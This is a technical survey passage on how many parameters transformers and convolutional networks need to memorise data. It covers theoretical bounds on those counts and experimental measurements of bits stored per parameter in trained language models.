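Transformers and convolutional networks use the same weights many times on each input. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector of d numbers. Its feed-forward layers apply the same small ReLU network to each token separately. Its self-attention layers add to each token's vector a weighted average of vectors computed from the whole sequence, giving more weight to tokens that match it better. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image. Counting labelings shows whether this sharing lets each parameter store more labels.

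### One label per sequence

The data points are now n sequences of m tokens each. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, study two tasks. In next-token prediction, each sequence has a single label, which the transformer outputs at the last token. In sequence-to-sequence prediction, every token has its own label.

The separation condition in these results requires any two token vectors, from the same sequence or different ones, to be either identical or at least delta apart. Two sequences may therefore share most of their words. With a fixed vocabulary, the condition holds automatically, and delta is the smallest distance between two word vectors. However, the transformers in these results receive no information about word order. "Ann called Bob." and "Bob called Ann." must have the same label because they contain the same tokens and end in the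 same full stop.

For one label per sequence, Kajitsuka and Sato prove that order √n parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, plus order d weights to read the tokens. This holds if m, 1/delta and the number of classes are at most polynomial in n. The transformer has width 14 and only one self-attention layer:

1. A feed-forward network turns each token into a number.
2. The self-attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence.
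3. A second feed-forward network looks up the label that belongs to this average and the last token, using the construction of Vardi and colleagues.

The difficult part is giving different sequences different averages with so few parameters. Fewer than n words are enough to tell the sequences apart. To find them, start with all sequences in one group. While some group contains two sequences with different word counts, choose a word whose count differs between them and split the group by that count. Each chosen word adds at least one group, and there can be at most n groups. Assign each chosen word a random whole number from 1 to n², and every other word 0. Two sequences with different counts of the chosen words have the same sum with probability at most 1/n². There are fewer than n²/2 such pairs, so some assignment gives every such pair different sums. The first network therefore has to memorise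 a label of about 2 · log2 n bits for each of fewer than n words, and order √n parameters suffice for that too.

For a million sequences, √n is 1,000, whether each sequence has ten tokens or a thousand. An ordinary network that reads a whole sequence at once needs m · d weights to take in every coordinate, while the transformer reuses the same weights, on the order of d of them, for every token.

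The lower bound of order √n comes from sequences that repeat a single token m times. Attention weights add up to 1, so averaging identical vectors returns the same vector. Softmax, which computes the weights using exponentials, therefore has no effect on these sequences. The transformer acts as a ReLU network on them, so the VC bound for ReLU networks of any depth applies. This argument needs n different tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 words provides only 50,000 such sequences, so the argument gives a bound of at most order √50,000, or about 224 parameters, however many sequences the dataset contains.

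### One label per token

If n sequences of m tokens have a separate label for every token, and all tokens differ, there are 2^(nm) labelings, and the model needs at least nm bits. Kajitsuka and Sato treat each token as the last token of its own copy of the sequence, which turns the task into next-token prediction for nm sequences. This takes order √(nm) parameters up to logarithms. For a million sequences of a thousand tokens, √(nm) is about 31,600. One attention layer is still enough to identify the context of each token, so the increase in parameters comes entirely from the number of labels.

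Kajitsuka and Sato prove a matching lower bound, of order √(nm/log(nm)), only for hard attention, in which each token attends only to the tokens with the highest score. Those tokens are determined by comparing polynomials, so Warren's bound on the signs of polynomials applies, but it does not cover the exponentials in softmax. It is an open question whether a softmax transformer could memorise the data with fewer parameters.

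Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, determine more precisely how depth and sequence length matter for hard attention. The VC dimension of a transformer with depth L and P parameters is at most of order

L · P · log(mP),

and some transformers reach order L · P · log(mP/L). Memorising n sequences with one binary label each therefore takes at least order n/(L · log(mP)) parameters. In the proof, each attention head adds on the order of m³ comparisons per sequence, but Warren's bound turns this number into a logarithm.

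The factor log m is real because a long input can serve as a lookup table. Suppose the input has 1,024 table positions and position t contains the ten binary digits of t. If the parameters store one position, attention can fetch the token there, and its ten digits are the labels of ten data points. Storing the position also takes ten bits, so the table does not reduce the information in the parameters; its only benefit is that one layer can read ten digits at once.

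For softmax, the known bounds are much further apart. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a softmax transformer of fixed size has a VC dimension of at most order m⁴ on inputs of length m. The bound is this large because attention computes about m² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the theorem that replaces Warren's bound has the square of this number in its exponent. The paper's lower bound is of order m, and it uses transformers whose positional encoding (the vectors that mark each token's place) changes with the labeling. At m = 1,000, the two bounds differ by a factor of about a billion, ignoring constants.

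### Fixed precision and chain of thought

The second network of Kajitsuka and Sato has weights of about √n bits. Its reduction in the number of parameters isn't possible at fixed precision. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, prove that order n parameters are then necessary for some datasets, and sufficient if the vocabulary and the sentence length stay constant. For example, labeling each of a million sequences with one of 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 million bits, or about 976,000 16-bit parameters.

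The lower bound also holds for transformers with chain of thought, which generate intermediate tokens before the answer. The parameters and the input determine these tokens, so the tokens add no information about the labels.

Chain of thought changes which datasets a transformer can memorise. Without positional encoding, a transformer that answers directly gives the same output for "a a" and "a a a a", because attention averages the token vectors and the average of identical vectors does not depend on how many there are. Once the transformer appends a different symbol, the average depends on the input's length, so it can distinguish the two inputs.

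### Symmetry in convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. If the network then keeps only the largest response over all positions, its output does not change when the image is shifted so that pixels leaving one side return on the other. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* covers threshold networks with this invariance, and extends the invariance to any finite group of rotations, reflections or shifts.

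An invariant network gives all shifted copies of an image the same label, so it cannot memorise a dataset that contains two of them. Its labels carry only one bit for each image that is distinct up to shifts. For example, a half turn of the square swaps corner A with C and B with D, so a network invariant under half turns realises only 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. Two of these, 0101 and 1010, are the only labelings of the corners that a single threshold neuron cannot realise.

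Separation must also account for the symmetry, so the distance between two images is taken as the smallest distance between one and any shifted copy of the other. A detailed photograph and a copy shifted by one pixel may be far apart in the ordinary sense, but their distance here is zero.

Sharing weights hardly weakens the counting bound for threshold networks. A filter with p parameters that visits s positions in each of n images labels ns image patches, so it can produce at most (ens/p)^p patterns. Multiplying over all filters, as for ordinary threshold networks, gives

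P ≥ n / log2(ens/2).

For a million images that are distinct up to shifts, with 784 positions each, this is about 33,300 parameters, compared with 49,000 without sharing.

The upper bound in the paper does not depend on n. It comes from adapting the algorithm of Dirksen and colleagues, which covers each class with balls, so that one filter covers a ball together with all its shifted copies. When three shifted copies of every image were added to the dataset, the fully connected network needed 3.98 times as many second-layer neurons on MNIST as the convolutional network needed filters, and 3.92 times as many on CIFAR-10. On the original images, which are already centred, the difference was smaller or absent.

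Even where the convolutional network needed fewer filters, it had more parameters in total. Each second-layer filter has a weight for every first-layer filter at every position. With 60 first-layer filters on MNIST, that is 47,041 parameters per second-layer filter, including the bias.

### Counting bits in trained transformers

The results so far show which parameters exist, but not which ones training finds. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information training puts into a model. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. These sequences have no pattern to learn, and each carries 704 bits, or 11 bits per token.

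If a trained model assigns a sequence probability p, a compression program can use the model to encode the sequence in about −log2 p bits. The number of memorised bits is 704 minus this length. For example, if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits and the model has memorised the other 640. The average number of memorised bits can never reach 704, because identifying one of the n training sequences still takes log2 n bits.

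As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew almost in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but to test whether one can tell that a given text was in the training data.)

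Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of fictional people with random birth dates, employers and other attributes. Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits, and with a million people, each name adds about 7 more. To convert a model's errors into stored bits, they proved a counting bound on the number of parameter settings that a model needs to reach a given accuracy. The bound averages over random datasets, since an architecture could have one fixed dataset built in without using any parameters.

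### Why the figures differ

No experiment has isolated the cause of the gap between 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter, but the two measurements differ in several ways. The biography models also had to learn sentences, but the 2-bit figure counts only names and attributes. Their training was also much shorter. Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 1,000 times, and with 100 presentations the capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with batches of 2,048 sequences, so a model with 35,700 training sequences saw each one about 57,000 times.

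Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the method of Morris and colleagues to measure how training time affects the amount a model memorises. When they trained all weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The figure was still rising slowly when training ended.

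Tan and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights on top of a frozen model. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers and 2.03 in the attention layers. On a frozen model with random weights, an adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's outputs were too small to make any token likely. Adding one trainable number to scale the outputs raised this to 3.23. The amount of information an adapter can store therefore depends on the rest of the network as well as on the adapter's parameter count.

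Measured capacity also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels.

### Facts in the embedding table

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could be trained to 100% accuracy on a set of facts. They used between 45 and 49,920 facts, each a random triple such as (Paris, capital of, France), with three relations in total. The width of the smallest one-layer transformer grew only like log n. The number of parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a trainable vector for each entity and relation, therefore grew like (log n)².

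The bit bound shows that the parameters outside the table cannot contain all the facts. The largest dataset has 16,640 entities and about 700,000 bits, and its transformer has only 4,617 parameters outside the table, which would have to hold 152 bits each. The table adds about 316,000 parameters, which brings the average down to 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets with at least 1,560 facts when they count every parameter.

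Another experiment kept 9,216 facts but changed the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, with only 522 parameters outside the table. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was small, so the other layers had to store more of the facts. The width had to be 45, with 24,975 parameters outside the table. Counting all parameters, the two models store about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter.

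The experiments also differ from the theorems in how they treat this table. Kajitsuka and Sato fix the token vectors in advance, so the network has to store all the information in the labels. In these experiments, the vectors are trained, so they can store the labels too.

Basareh and colleagues found that the apparent scaling depends on how carefully they tuned training. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the parameter count outside the table grew like n^1.5, faster than the number of facts. Adding layers at a fixed width of 8 helped less than proportionally, although the deeper models used most of the training budget and might have improved with a larger one.

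### Sixteen bits and what they hold

| Measurement | Stored data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit parameters | random sequences | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit parameters | random sequences | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | random sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | random sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | biographies | 2 |
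| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | biographies | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues, at least 1,560 facts | random triples, all correct | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |

A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, and every figure in the table is far below that. The average over the individual models, 3.51 bits per parameter, is 22% of that limit. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the capacity by only 9%, so training left most of the additional bits unused for storage.

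Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained 16-bit parameters to 8 bits without a noticeable loss, so each 8-bit parameter still held 2 bits of facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The bit bound does not explain this drop, since a 4-bit parameter has room for 2 bits. Rounding destroyed information that a network trained for 4-bit weights might have kept.

Some of the unused space is unavoidable because different parameters can produce the same function. For example, reordering the neurons inside a feed-forward layer doesn't change the layer's output. But with 1,024 neurons and token vectors of 256 numbers, this wastes only about 8,800 of the layer's 8.4 million bits, or 0.1%, which is too little to explain the gap between 3.5 and 16 bits per parameter.

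### From trained models to the smallest network

A trained model that reproduces its data is a construction showing that its number of parameters is enough for that dataset and that training can find suitable values. At 3.5 bits per parameter, memorising a million random bits would take about 286,000 parameters, while the bit bound requires at least 62,500 parameters of 16 bits. The smallest network that can memorise them could have any number of parameters between these two figures.

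The levelling-off in the experiments does not narrow this range, because it only shows where a particular training procedure stops improving. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, may not find the best solution, so they measure a lower bound on capacity. Tan and colleagues and Basareh and colleagues made gains with longer or better-tuned training, which confirms that the point where improvement stops can change with the training procedure.

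The experiments also don't test memorisation in the strict sense. They use a few random datasets, and random labels can be easier to fit than the worst ones, as Cover's count shows for a single neuron. A model at the maximum that Morris and colleagues measured may also have stored many sequences only in part. In the biography experiments, models recalled nearly everything only when the dataset contained at most about 1.8 bits per parameter.

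The near-linear growth in these measurements is consistent with the √n theorem for transformers, because that theorem relies on weights of about √n bits. At fixed precision, the number of parameters must grow linearly with the number of examples, and only the constant is uncertain. The threshold network of Harel and colleagues uses nearly all of its stored bits for labels on large sets of binary inputs, but no comparable construction is known for a transformer with 16-bit parameters.
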